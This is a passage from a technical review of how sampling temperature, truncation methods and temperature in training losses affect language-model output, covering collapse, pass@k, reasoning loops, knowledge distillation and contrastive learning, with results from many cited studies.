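| Model and task | Training loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-1B, stories | Standard | 81.4% | 8.9% |
| Olmo-1B, stories | c-Div | 54.2% | 11.9% |
| Olmo-1B, stories | λ-PR | 81.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, stories | Standard | 77.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, stories | λ-PR | 59.9% | 19.0% |
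| Olmo-1B, MathQA | Standard | 42.0% | 36.6% |
| Olmo-1B, MathQA | c-Div | 30.1% | 46.1% |
| Olmo-1B, MathQA | λ-PR | 6.4% | 48.1% |

For stories, λ-PR gave Olmo-1B more recall with almost no loss of precision, while the larger Llama model lost 17 points of precision. The MathQA gains are mostly an artefact of the measure. Adding precision and recall gives pass@100, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. It fell from 78.6% with the standard loss to 76.2% for the model retrained with c-Div and 54.5% for the one retrained with λ-PR.

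On MathQA, a Llama 3.1-8B model tuned to follow instructions had 6.7% precision and 49% recall with the standard loss at T = 1. With c-Div at T = 0.8, it had the same recall and a higher precision of 8.7%. Verine and colleagues want developers to use their losses this way, training for coverage and then lowering the temperature when precision matters. They also report that the new losses can be less stable in training than the standard one.

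### Cutting off the tail

The usual remedy for errors in the tail is truncation. The most common methods differ in how they choose which tokens to keep:

- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p removes any token that is less than a set fraction as likely as the top-ranked one.

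In the earlier breakfast example, "toast", "porridge", "curry" and "gravel" had probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. Top-k with k = 2, top-p with p = 0.95 and min-p with a fraction of 0.05 all keep only toast and porridge. They remove gravel, an error, but also curry, an unusual but real breakfast.

The order of operations also matters for top-p and min-p. If the program raises the temperature to 2 before applying them, the same settings no longer exclude curry but still exclude gravel. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order, because temperature doesn't change their ranking.

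Hewitt and colleagues see truncation as an attempt to undo the smoothing in their mixture by finding the tokens that have nonzero probability under the true distribution. By this standard, top-p often cuts too much. GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other surname. Their own method, η-sampling, removes a token only if its probability is below both a small fixed threshold and a second threshold that falls as the distribution becomes more spread out.

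No probability threshold can always remove every invalid token and keep every valid one. If the model gives an invalid token a higher probability than a valid one, any threshold that removes the first also removes the second. Finlayson and colleagues prove that if a model never underestimates a token's log probability by more than δ, every token to which it gives a probability above 1 − e^(−δ) is valid. But this threshold can also remove many valid tokens. For a model that might give some token as little as half its true probability, the threshold is 50%, which leaves at most one token.

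Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written stories, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and measured how often each truncation method would have excluded the token the writer chose. Top-k with k = 10 excluded about 18% of the writers' tokens. Top-k with k = 50 and top-p with p = 0.9 each excluded about 8%. Methods with a probability threshold did better, but even the best setting excluded about 4%. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, the excluded tokens were disproportionately content words, which carry most of a text's specific information.

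Truncation can also lower measured recall without improving precision. In the story-writing test of Verine and colleagues, top-p sampling at p = 0.9 reduced recall from 8.6% to 5.8% and precision from 84.8% to 80.5%. At p = 0.5, precision was almost perfect, but recall was 0.1%. If truncated samples become training data, the excluded tokens are missing from that data.

### When models collapse

For tasks with a single correct answer, losing unusual wording may not matter much, and truncation is useful mainly for preventing collapse. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder multiple-choice questions that need longer reasoning (MMLU-Pro).

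When temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B, Hermes-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3-8B. The other seven lost at most ten points. Hermes-3-8B lost half as much as Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same base model but different further training.

At a temperature of 1.3, the fragile models more often ran into the length limit or never stated an answer, but they did not give more wrong answers. A response typically began sensibly, lost coherence partway through and continued as random words. Llama-3.1-8B did this so often that only 19 of its 150 MMLU-Pro responses ended with an answer in the requested form. Of those 19, 15 were correct, which matches its accuracy on the same questions under greedy decoding.

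The sturdier models also collapse if the temperature is high enough. La Rosa counted a model as collapsed when its accuracy fell below half of its accuracy at temperature 0.7. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 1.3, and Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B at 1.5. On GSM8K, where answers are shorter, they did not collapse until 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0 respectively.

Truncation recovered much of the lost accuracy. The table shows MMLU-Pro scores for three fragile models, with truncation applied after temperature. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit.

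| Model | T = 0.7, no truncation | T = 1.3, no truncation | T = 1.3, top-p | T = 1.3, top-k | T = 1.3, min-p | T = 1.3, top-nσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 26.8% | 39.5% | 48.8% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 42.7% | 26.0% | 38.7% | 34.7% | 46.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.0% | 38.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 55.3% | 59.3% |

Top-p did worst on Llama-3.1-8B because the high temperature had already flattened the distribution, which left many bad tokens within the top 95% of probability. Truncating before applying the temperature raised the top-p score from 16.0% to 37.5%.

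Truncation brought no clear benefit at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0 on the six sturdier models La Rosa tested with it. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per task, gains of up to nine points remain possible. La Rosa measured only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the surviving answers at high temperature were more varied.

### Are real rare sequences too likely or too unlikely at T = 1?

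If models gave real rare events too little probability, a higher temperature might seem to correct the error. It is difficult to check directly whether they do, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore used an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2-sized model on web text and treated its output as the language, so that they could compute the exact probability of every sentence. Then they trained new models on a million of these sentences and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones.

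The new models underestimated the probability of real sentences, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Some underestimation is unavoidable. If P is the true distribution and Q is the model's, the average of log P(x) − log Q(x) over real sentences is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. Rare sentences also tend to be longer, so errors build up over more tokens.

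To find where the probability missing from real sentences went, LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted and replaced tokens in real sentences, up to 30 times each. The models overestimated the probability of the heavily scrambled versions, but not of common sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation of real ones, but the improvement levelled off.

These were small models learning an artificial language, and newer measurements on real text are more favourable. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that the share of tokens in human text that fall outside a truncation boundary closely matches the probability the model places there. For instance, top-k with k = 50 removes about 8% of the model's probability and about 8% of the tokens people wrote. The tail as a whole therefore has roughly the right total probability at T = 1, which fits the earlier finding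 that adjusting the temperature barely improves a base model's predictions. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that a correct total doesn't show that the probability within the tail is on the right tokens.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) offers some evidence that models keep most of their ability to rank valid sentences above invalid ones when both are rare. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checks whether a model gives the correct one a higher probability. Replacing common words with very rare ones made the sentences much less likely, but accuracy fell only slightly. The largest drop was for Gemma-4-31B, from 78.6% to 76.0%. Raising the temperature makes this ranking less useful, because it flattens the distribution and narrows the gap in probability between valid and invalid sentences.

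The problem gets worse when a model continues from its own text. Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises as generated texts grow longer. They suggest this happens because the model has seen rare tokens too seldom to predict well what follows them. Instruction tuning lowers the entropy, but in the largest models it lowers it too far, leaving the output less varied than the models' loss on human text would warrant.

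A better correction would have to use more than a token's own probability. Cao and colleagues prove that a model's entropy can in principle be corrected without increasing its loss on human text, by also using how uncertain the text would become after each candidate token. A rare word followed by predictable text would keep more of its probability than one followed by text that is hard to predict. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every token at every position, so it requires far too much computation to use.

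## Which temperature works best when a model may try many times?

The best temperature usually rises with the number of attempts. For example, a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, an early programming model, did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt per problem and at 0.8 with 100 attempts (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). At very low temperatures, models that write long chains of reasoning often get stuck repeating themselves.

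### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@k extends the pass@1 and pass@100 scores used earlier to any number of attempts k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over all problems. A problem with a 1% chance per attempt has a pass@100 of 63%.

The measure assumes that correct answers can be identified, for example by running tests on a program. Without such a check, a developer might choose the most common answer and miss a correct one that appears only rarely.

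### Why more attempts favour a higher temperature

Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. On an easy problem, the correct answer is the model's most likely one, at 70%, and three wrong answers have 10% each. On a hard problem, a wrong answer has 90%, and ten others have 1% each, including the correct one. Treating each answer as a single token gives:

| Temperature | Success per attempt, easy | Success per attempt, hard | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
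|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.2% | 0.012% | 47.1% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 54.8% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 5.1% | 26.0% | 49.8% | 70.4% | 99.7% |

With one attempt, the low temperature works best because it does best on the easy problems. With three, the temperatures are almost tied. With ten, the easy problems are nearly always solved at any of the three temperatures, so the result depends on the hard ones. Real answers have many tokens, and for many models the errors caused by a high temperature would stop the gains well before T = 2.

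*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) shows why the usual explanation, that variety helps more when a model has many attempts, is incomplete. For any single problem, pass@k increases with p, so the temperature with the highest p is best for every k. In the example, the best of the three temperatures is always 0.5 for the easy problems and 2 for the hard ones.

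How much each problem counts depends on k. A small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. At T = 1 and k = 10, this factor is 9 for the hard problems and 0.0002 for the easy ones.

Jeong proves that the best temperature for a whole benchmark cannot fall as the number of attempts, k, grows if two conditions hold. Raising the temperature must help low-success problems proportionally more than high-success ones (or hurt them less), and the score for each k must have a single peak as temperature varies.

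When these conditions fail, the best temperature can instead fall as the number of attempts grows. In one of Jeong's artificial examples, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the success rate from 70% to 10% on a fifth of the problems and raises it from 20% to 80% on the rest. A temperature of 1 is best for a single attempt, even though the first group then has only a 10% success rate. With three attempts the best temperature is 0.72, and with very many it approaches 0.42.

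Results on real models also vary. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports that a temperature of 0.8 lowered pass@100 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters. According to *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025), models whose training data is closer to the task tend to do best at higher temperatures.

### Mixing temperatures across attempts

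If the best temperature differs between problems, a developer could spread the attempts over several temperatures. Wu and colleagues tried this with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were competition mathematics, programming and questions about what story characters believe. For each problem, they sampled 1,024 answers at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy answer.

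Different temperatures solved different hard problems. A problem counted as solved if any answer was correct. Pooling answers from different temperatures gave an average score 7.3 points higher than 1,024 answers per problem at T = 0.6 alone. But the pool had about 12,300 answers per problem, twelve times as many, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

Wu and colleagues ran only one test that compared mixed temperatures with a single temperature using a similar total number of answers. It used Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. With 13,312 answers at one temperature, the model reached some additional correct final answers, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning behind them invalid. Mixing temperatures solved two more problems than the single temperature. This is some evidence for mixing, but it comes from one model and two problems.

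Some of the differences between temperatures may also be due to chance. Qwen3-4B solved one AIME problem in two of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. Even if its true success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would fail about 14% of the time.

Wu and colleagues reduced computation by between 27% and 46%, depending on the model, by dropping the lowest temperatures and stopping early on easy problems. They stopped sampling once at least 80% of the answers at each temperature agreed and all the temperatures had the same majority answer. These changes preserved nearly all the gains in mathematics and programming, but on the story questions they cut Qwen3-1.7B's score from 55% to 42%.

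#### The comparison at equal budgets

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz made the missing comparison in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), testing four models of up to 20 billion parameters on three benchmarks. They typically sampled 1,500 answers per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They then used the success rates to calculate the best way to divide a budget of up to 1,024 attempts among the temperatures.

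The best mix of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Its advantage was much smaller when the single temperature could change with the number of attempts. Dividing the attempts evenly over all temperatures did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature but required no tuning.

Mixing temperatures helps so little partly because it leaves fewer attempts at each one. Suppose two problems each have a 1% success rate at their own best temperature and almost 0% at the other problem's best temperature. Splitting 100 attempts evenly between the two temperatures solves each problem 39.5% of the time. Using all 100 attempts at an intermediate temperature with a 0.6% success rate on both problems would solve each 45.2% of the time. In this simple case, splitting is better only if the intermediate rate is less than about half the peak rate.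 Orly and colleagues found that many problems of similar difficulty share a temperature at which each has at least half its peak success rate, although the overlap shrinks slowly as problems get harder.

The choice of temperature matters mainly for problems that the model might or might not solve in the attempts allowed. With 100 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a problem if each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and almost certainly fail if the chance is one in 100,000. A developer can therefore tune a single temperature to the problems in between.

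The analysis has two weaknesses. Orly and colleagues fitted each problem's success rate with a single-peaked curve, which cannot reveal problems with two good temperatures, though they reported no clear sign of such problems in the data. They also excluded problems whose peak success rate was below one in 1,000, which removed some of the hardest problems, where mixing might help most. The analysis is still much stronger evidence than the 7.3-point gain, and it suggests that mixing is mainly useful when a developer cannot tune the temperature.

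### Changing the temperature within an answer

Mixing temperatures across attempts still applies a single temperature to all the tokens in each answer. In a worked calculation, a different word is often harmless, but a different number can make the result wrong. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that has reached "So the cleats cost". The most likely next token, 20, leads to the correct answer of 115, while another likely token, 30, leads to a wrong answer of 105.

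Their method, selective sampling, uses greedy decoding where a random choice is likely to cause an error and ordinary sampling everywhere else. They define the sampling risk at a position as

risk = R(greedy) − average R(one sampled token, then greedy)

where R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. To measure this, they started with solutions that the model got right under greedy decoding. At each position, they substituted several likely alternatives for the next token and completed each version greedily. They then trained a simple linear classifier to recognise risky positions from the model's internal activations, which is fast enough to run at every token.

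Troshin and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 25 answers per problem. They varied the temperature and plotted accuracy against diversity, measured as the share of distinct word sequences among the correct answers. The table gives the area under each curve, so a higher number means a better combination of the two:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
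| Temperature adjusted by entropy | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The entropy method probably does worse because entropy is high both when many wordings would work and when the model spreads probability across several possible numbers. Selective sampling helped little at temperatures up to 0.5, where there are fewer errors to prevent.

Developers would have to train a new classifier for each model, and the main tests covered only mathematics. The diversity measure also counts differences in wording, so two answers can score as diverse even if they use the same method. The results therefore show that selective sampling can make high temperatures safer, but they don't show that it solves more problems in a given number of attempts.

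### Why reasoning models loop at low temperature

Reasoning models at low temperatures often repeat the same text until they run out of tokens, although a low temperature might seem ideal for long reasoning, where one bad step can spoil the answer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid such loops.

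In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping on AIME problems, counting a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Every model looped less often as the temperature rose.

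If the smaller model had learned to imitate the larger one perfectly, it would loop no more often. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

The role of model size is less clear. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relationship between looping and size across a wide range of models, using tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Even in this data, the looping rate fell with size among Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. Among the Qwen3 models, it stayed close to 30%.

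#### How a learning error becomes a loop

Pipis and colleagues reproduced the problem in a small transformer trained on walks through artificial mazes. Each maze has a start, a junction with five paths and a goal at the end of one path. At the junction, the training walks take the correct path 50% of the time, take a wrong path 20% and return to the start 30%.

The model had trouble learning which path was correct. A model that cannot tell the paths apart does best in training by splitting their combined 70% equally, at 14% each. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely move, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. A perfect learner would give the correct path 50%, and greedy decoding would choose that path instead. As in the earlier example of naming the day of the week, a low temperature favours the option whose probability is not split among alternatives. In a real model,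 the easy move might be restating a known fact, and the hard one finding the next step of a proof.

Raising the temperature lets the model escape loops, but the model still gives the correct path too little probability. At T = 1, its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal 72% of the time, whereas a perfect learner would almost always reach it within the same limit. Similarly, OpenThinker3 seldom loops at high temperatures but still writes longer responses than QwQ-32B.

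Temperature helps more when the learning error is small. In another maze experiment, the training walks chose all five paths equally often. The trained model gave one or two paths slightly more probability, and these tended to be the same ones on each return to the junction. Greedy decoding kept choosing those paths and reached the goal only 44% of the time. Sampling at the positive temperatures tested raised this to about 99%, and at T = 1 the walks were about as long as a perfect learner's.

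A loop can also become harder to escape the longer it lasts. Pipis and colleagues found that real models become more confident in the repeated text as the repetition continues.

#### Fewer loops do not always mean better answers

In a story-rating task in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the looping rate of Qwen3-8B from 14.5% to 4.5%, but the model's agreement with the reference ratings fell slightly, from 0.497 to 0.482. Duan and colleagues found that loops of repeated digits persisted at a temperature of 1.

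Penalising repetition directly has a similar limitation. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that one such penalty cut the looping rate in very long texts from at least 95% to between 27% and 38% at T = 1. The new text was more varied, but its judged quality changed by at most 0.2 points.

Repetition loops are still a practical problem at ordinary settings, especially in structured output such as lists and code. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports loop rates of 21% for Qwen3-4B and 16% for Llama-3.1-8B on structured prompts, compared with 0% and 7% on prose.

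Changing the training data can address the cause. In the maze with five equally common paths, Pipis and colleagues made the training walks slightly more likely to take paths they had not yet visited. The retrained model reached the goal every time under greedy decoding, without entering any path twice.

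## What does temperature do inside the training loss?

A temperature in the training loss changes how strongly each class or example affects the model's weights, so its effects can last even if the finished model always runs at T = 1. The loss uses the tempered probabilities directly, so temperature has an effect without any sampling. Developers use such a temperature to train small models to match a larger model's probabilities, classifiers on labelled data, and models that learn which images resemble each other.

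### Learning from a teacher's small probabilities

Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of a larger model, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the version with a temperature. An ordinary label gives only the correct class, whereas the teacher's probabilities, or soft targets, also show how likely each wrong class is. For example, a classifier has a very small chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot.

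The difficulty is that these probabilities can be too small to affect the loss. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier gives one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another 2, the two chances are reversed. The ratio shows which 2s look like 3s, and raising the temperature makes it visible to the student. Ignoring the other seven digits, the first image's probabilities are:

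| Temperature | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 53.9% | 27.0% | 19.1% |

Write v for the teacher's logits and z for the student's. The distillation loss is the cross-entropy between their tempered probabilities:

C = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p = softmax(v/T) and q = softmax(z/T)

Because both models use the same temperature, a student that exactly matches the teacher's tempered probabilities has the same logits as the teacher, up to an additive constant. At T = 1, it therefore gives the teacher's original probabilities. A student trained on tempered samples would instead learn the tempered frequencies.

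#### The gradient and the T² factor

The log probability in the loss is log qᵢ = zᵢ/T − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Differentiating the loss, and using the fact that the teacher's probabilities add up to 1, gives

∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

When T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If there are N classes and each model's logits average zero, then qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T)/N and pᵢ ≈ (1 + vᵢ/T)/N, so

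∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²)

At high temperatures, the gradient of the distillation loss shrinks roughly as 1/T², so doubling T cuts it to about a quarter. One factor of 1/T comes from dividing the logits by T, and the other from tempering, which brings the teacher's and student's probabilities closer together. Hinton and colleagues multiply the distillation loss by T² to compensate. When the student also learns from the correct labels at T = 1, changing the temperature without this correction would change the balance between the two losses.

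The formula also shows that small probabilities have more influence on the gradient, relative to large ones, at high temperature. Suppose the teacher gives a class a probability of 10^−9 and the student gives it 10^−6. At T = 1, the gradient for that class is only about 10^−6. At a high temperature, the gradient depends on the gap between the logits, so a thousandfold error has about the same effect whether the probability is tiny or large.

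Matching the teacher's most negative logits is not always an advantage, because the teacher's training barely constrains them and they may be mostly noise. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each of two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. A student that small cannot match all the logits, and a moderate temperature puts less weight on the least reliable ones.

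#### A digit the student never saw

The large network in these experiments made 67 errors on the MNIST test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone, and 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft targets at T = 20.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student's training targets for other digits still gave "3" a small probability. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised 87% of the threes despite never training on one.

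Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for "3", a constant added to that logit, was much too low. Raising the bias by 3.5 multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 33. With this change, the student made 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, and recognised 98.6% of the threes. Errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. Hinton and colleagues chose the value 3.5 to give the best result on the test set, so the corrected score somewhat overstates the student's accuracy.

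They also trained a student on only 7s and 8s. Its error rate was 47.3%, which fell to 13.2% when they lowered the biases for those two digits by 7.6. In both experiments, the student learned much of what the missing digits look like from the soft targets, but not how often they occur.

A teacher can also pass on its bias against rare classes to the student. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) adds up a teacher's probabilities over a batch of images. With balanced data, the common, medium and rare groups of classes each totaled about 21. With unbalanced data, the totals were 27.88, 19.28 and 16.83. *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) warns that plain distillation can therefore reduce accuracy on rare classes. One of the remedies it lists, DiVE, flattens the teacher's predictions before distillation.

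### The best distillation temperature for language models

Recent studies disagree about which temperature is best for language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested temperatures from 0.5 to 10 in pre-training, with students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters and teachers of up to 7.75 billion. Students of every size had the lowest loss on real text at T = 1. Temperatures above 3 especially harmed the smaller students.

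Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of language. An image of a 2 has one correct label, but a sentence has many valid continuations, and the student needs to learn their relative probabilities. The targets at T = 1 already contain these probabilities.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, get better results at higher temperatures when students learn to follow instructions. They compare two losses. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), has the same gradient as the loss of Hinton and colleagues. The reverse divergence, Σ q log(q/p), weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Its gradient is

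(qᵢ/T) × (log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − D)

where D is the reverse divergence itself. The factor qᵢ means that a token the student has almost stopped producing receives little correction. If the teacher gives a token 1% and the student gives it 0.01%, with a single alternative taking the rest, the forward loss corrects the token about 21 times as strongly at T = 1.

In one experiment, a GPT-2 student with about 0.1 billion parameters wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The scores measure how closely the finished student's answers overlap with reference answers, using a metric called ROUGE-L:

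| Distillation temperature | Forward loss | Reverse loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16.95 | 19.97 |
| 1.5 | 17.77 | 20.41 |
| 2.5 | 20.57 | 19.63 |
| 3.5 | 21.24 | 18.87 |

Luong and Chen explain that a higher temperature gives the forward loss new targets, with more probability on unlikely tokens, while it mostly rescales the updates of the reverse loss. The contrast was weaker when they distilled a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model into one with 1.3 billion, where tuning the temperature raised the forward score by 4.08 points and the reverse score by 3.46. However, an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, preferred the tuned model to the T = 1 model in 57.7% of comparisons for the forward loss and 42.3% for the reverse loss.

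The conflict with Busbridge and colleagues may arise because the studies measure different things. Loss on real text scores the student's probabilities, whereas ROUGE-L scores its answers. A student could write better answers while giving less accurate probabilities. GPT-2 and OPT are also old models, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to current ones.

Smaller experiments do not settle the question. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a tiny GPT-style student learned less from its teacher as the temperature rose from 1 to 4. A measure of their agreement fell from 1.85% to 0.11% on correct predictions and from 6.32% to 2.20% on incorrect ones. In a pilot for *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), applying a temperature of 0.75 to the teacher's logits gave the best result, but each temperature had only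 one training run. If a student at T = 1 matches a teacher at T = 0.75, it learns a sharpened version of the teacher's original distribution.

#### When the targets leave out the tail

Storing a teacher's full output takes about 129 kilobytes per token of text with a vocabulary of about 32,000, so developers often keep only the most likely tokens. Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping the top 128 (top-k) raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats, units of entropy based on natural logarithms, and that top-p at 0.9 raised it by 0.13. These truncated targets give every excluded token a probability of zero, which trains the student to suppress the tail. Real text sometimes continues with an excluded token, and giving the real next token 30% of the weight in the loss reduced the increase from top-k to within 0.01 nats.

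Other methods rescale both models' probabilities over the teacher's top tokens, so the tail doesn't affect the loss. In the earlier breakfast example, the teacher gives "toast" 90% and "porridge" 9%. If the loss covers only these two, a student could give them 50% and 5%, put the remaining 45% on "gravel", and still have the lowest possible loss, because the ratio of "toast" to "porridge" is still ten to one. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that this kind of loss steadily increases the student's tail probability and entropy.

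The neglected tokens can be common in the data. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) examined a 1-billion-parameter Llama student with targets limited to 256 tokens. The tokens that accumulated the most probability outside the targets were common word fragments, which are plausible at many positions but seldom the most likely choice.

### A temperature in the classifier's own softmax

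A classifier can also learn from ordinary labels with its logits divided by T. In principle the network could cancel the division by making its logits T times larger, so the temperature does not limit which probabilities the network can produce, but it does change how the network learns those probabilities.

*Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) shows that early in training, temperature acts partly like a change in the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights. The effective learning rate is the nominal rate divided by T², because the gradient contains one factor of 1/T and the resulting change in the logits is divided by T again before the softmax.

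A developer could offset that by raising the learning rate, but the temperature would still affect how much the network's internal features change. At a high temperature, the logits have to change a lot before the predictions do, so the weights move far enough to alter those features early in training. At a low temperature, small changes in the logits are enough to fit the labels, and the network behaves more like a linear model with fixed features.

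The best temperature depended heavily on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the best temperature for one type of network was about 0.1 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, and about 100 without it. On the larger ImageNet dataset, a ResNet-50 improved from 76.51% to 77.37% at a temperature of about 3.3. On film reviews, the best average result came at a temperature near 1. Very high temperatures sometimes produced the best single run, but they made training less stable.

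In the CIFAR-10 experiments without batch normalisation, most networks ended training with tempered logits of about the same size, whatever the temperature. Agarwala and colleagues conclude that the differences in accuracy came from how the networks learned rather than from their final confidence. No general rule yet exists for choosing the temperature. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) notes that developers usually leave it at 1 or find a value by trial and error, and proposes a formula instead.

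*Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) explains that removing the temperature after training sharpens the output. Suppose a language model trains with its logits divided by T = 2 and learns to give "mat", "sofa" and "piano" their true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without that division, its logits produce 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022, the same probabilities as an ordinary model sampled at T = 0.5. A high temperature during training can therefore make rare outputs less common when the model is used.

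#### Compressed representations

*Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) found that high-temperature training also compresses what image classifiers learn. The paper measured the rank of the logits, roughly the number of independent directions in which the logits vary across images. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the rank fell from 947 to 128 when the logits started out small, which is equivalent to a high temperature.

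At a high temperature, the network initially gives all classes nearly equal probabilities, and it can reduce the loss only by making its logits much larger. It does this fastest when successive layers amplify the same few directions. If ten layers each amplify one direction by a factor of 1.5 and another by 1.1, the first grows 58-fold and the second only 2.6-fold. The dominant directions then also restrict later updates to the weights, which makes it harder for the other directions to recover.

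The compressed networks often had similar accuracy on familiar kinds of images but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Masarczyk and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features from each layer of ResNet-50, using images from a different dataset. The last layer fell 5% short of the best layer in the ordinary network and 22% short in the compressed one.

Compression made it easier to detect that an image was unfamiliar. When a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 was shown images from CIFAR-10, its detection score rose from 63.7% to 77.0%, where guessing would score 50%. These experiments cover only image classifiers, and neither they nor those of Agarwala and colleagues test classes that are rare in the training data. Losing directions could hurt such classes, but that is a guess.

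### Contrastive learning and rare classes

Contrastive learning trains a model without class labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation. Training pulls together the representations of two altered copies of the same image and pushes different images apart. For image i, the usual loss is

Lᵢ = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where sᵢᵢ is the similarity between the two copies, sᵢⱼ is the similarity to another image j, and τ is the temperature. Similarities range from −1 to 1. The push away from image j is proportional to (1/τ) × exp(sᵢⱼ/τ), divided by the same sum.

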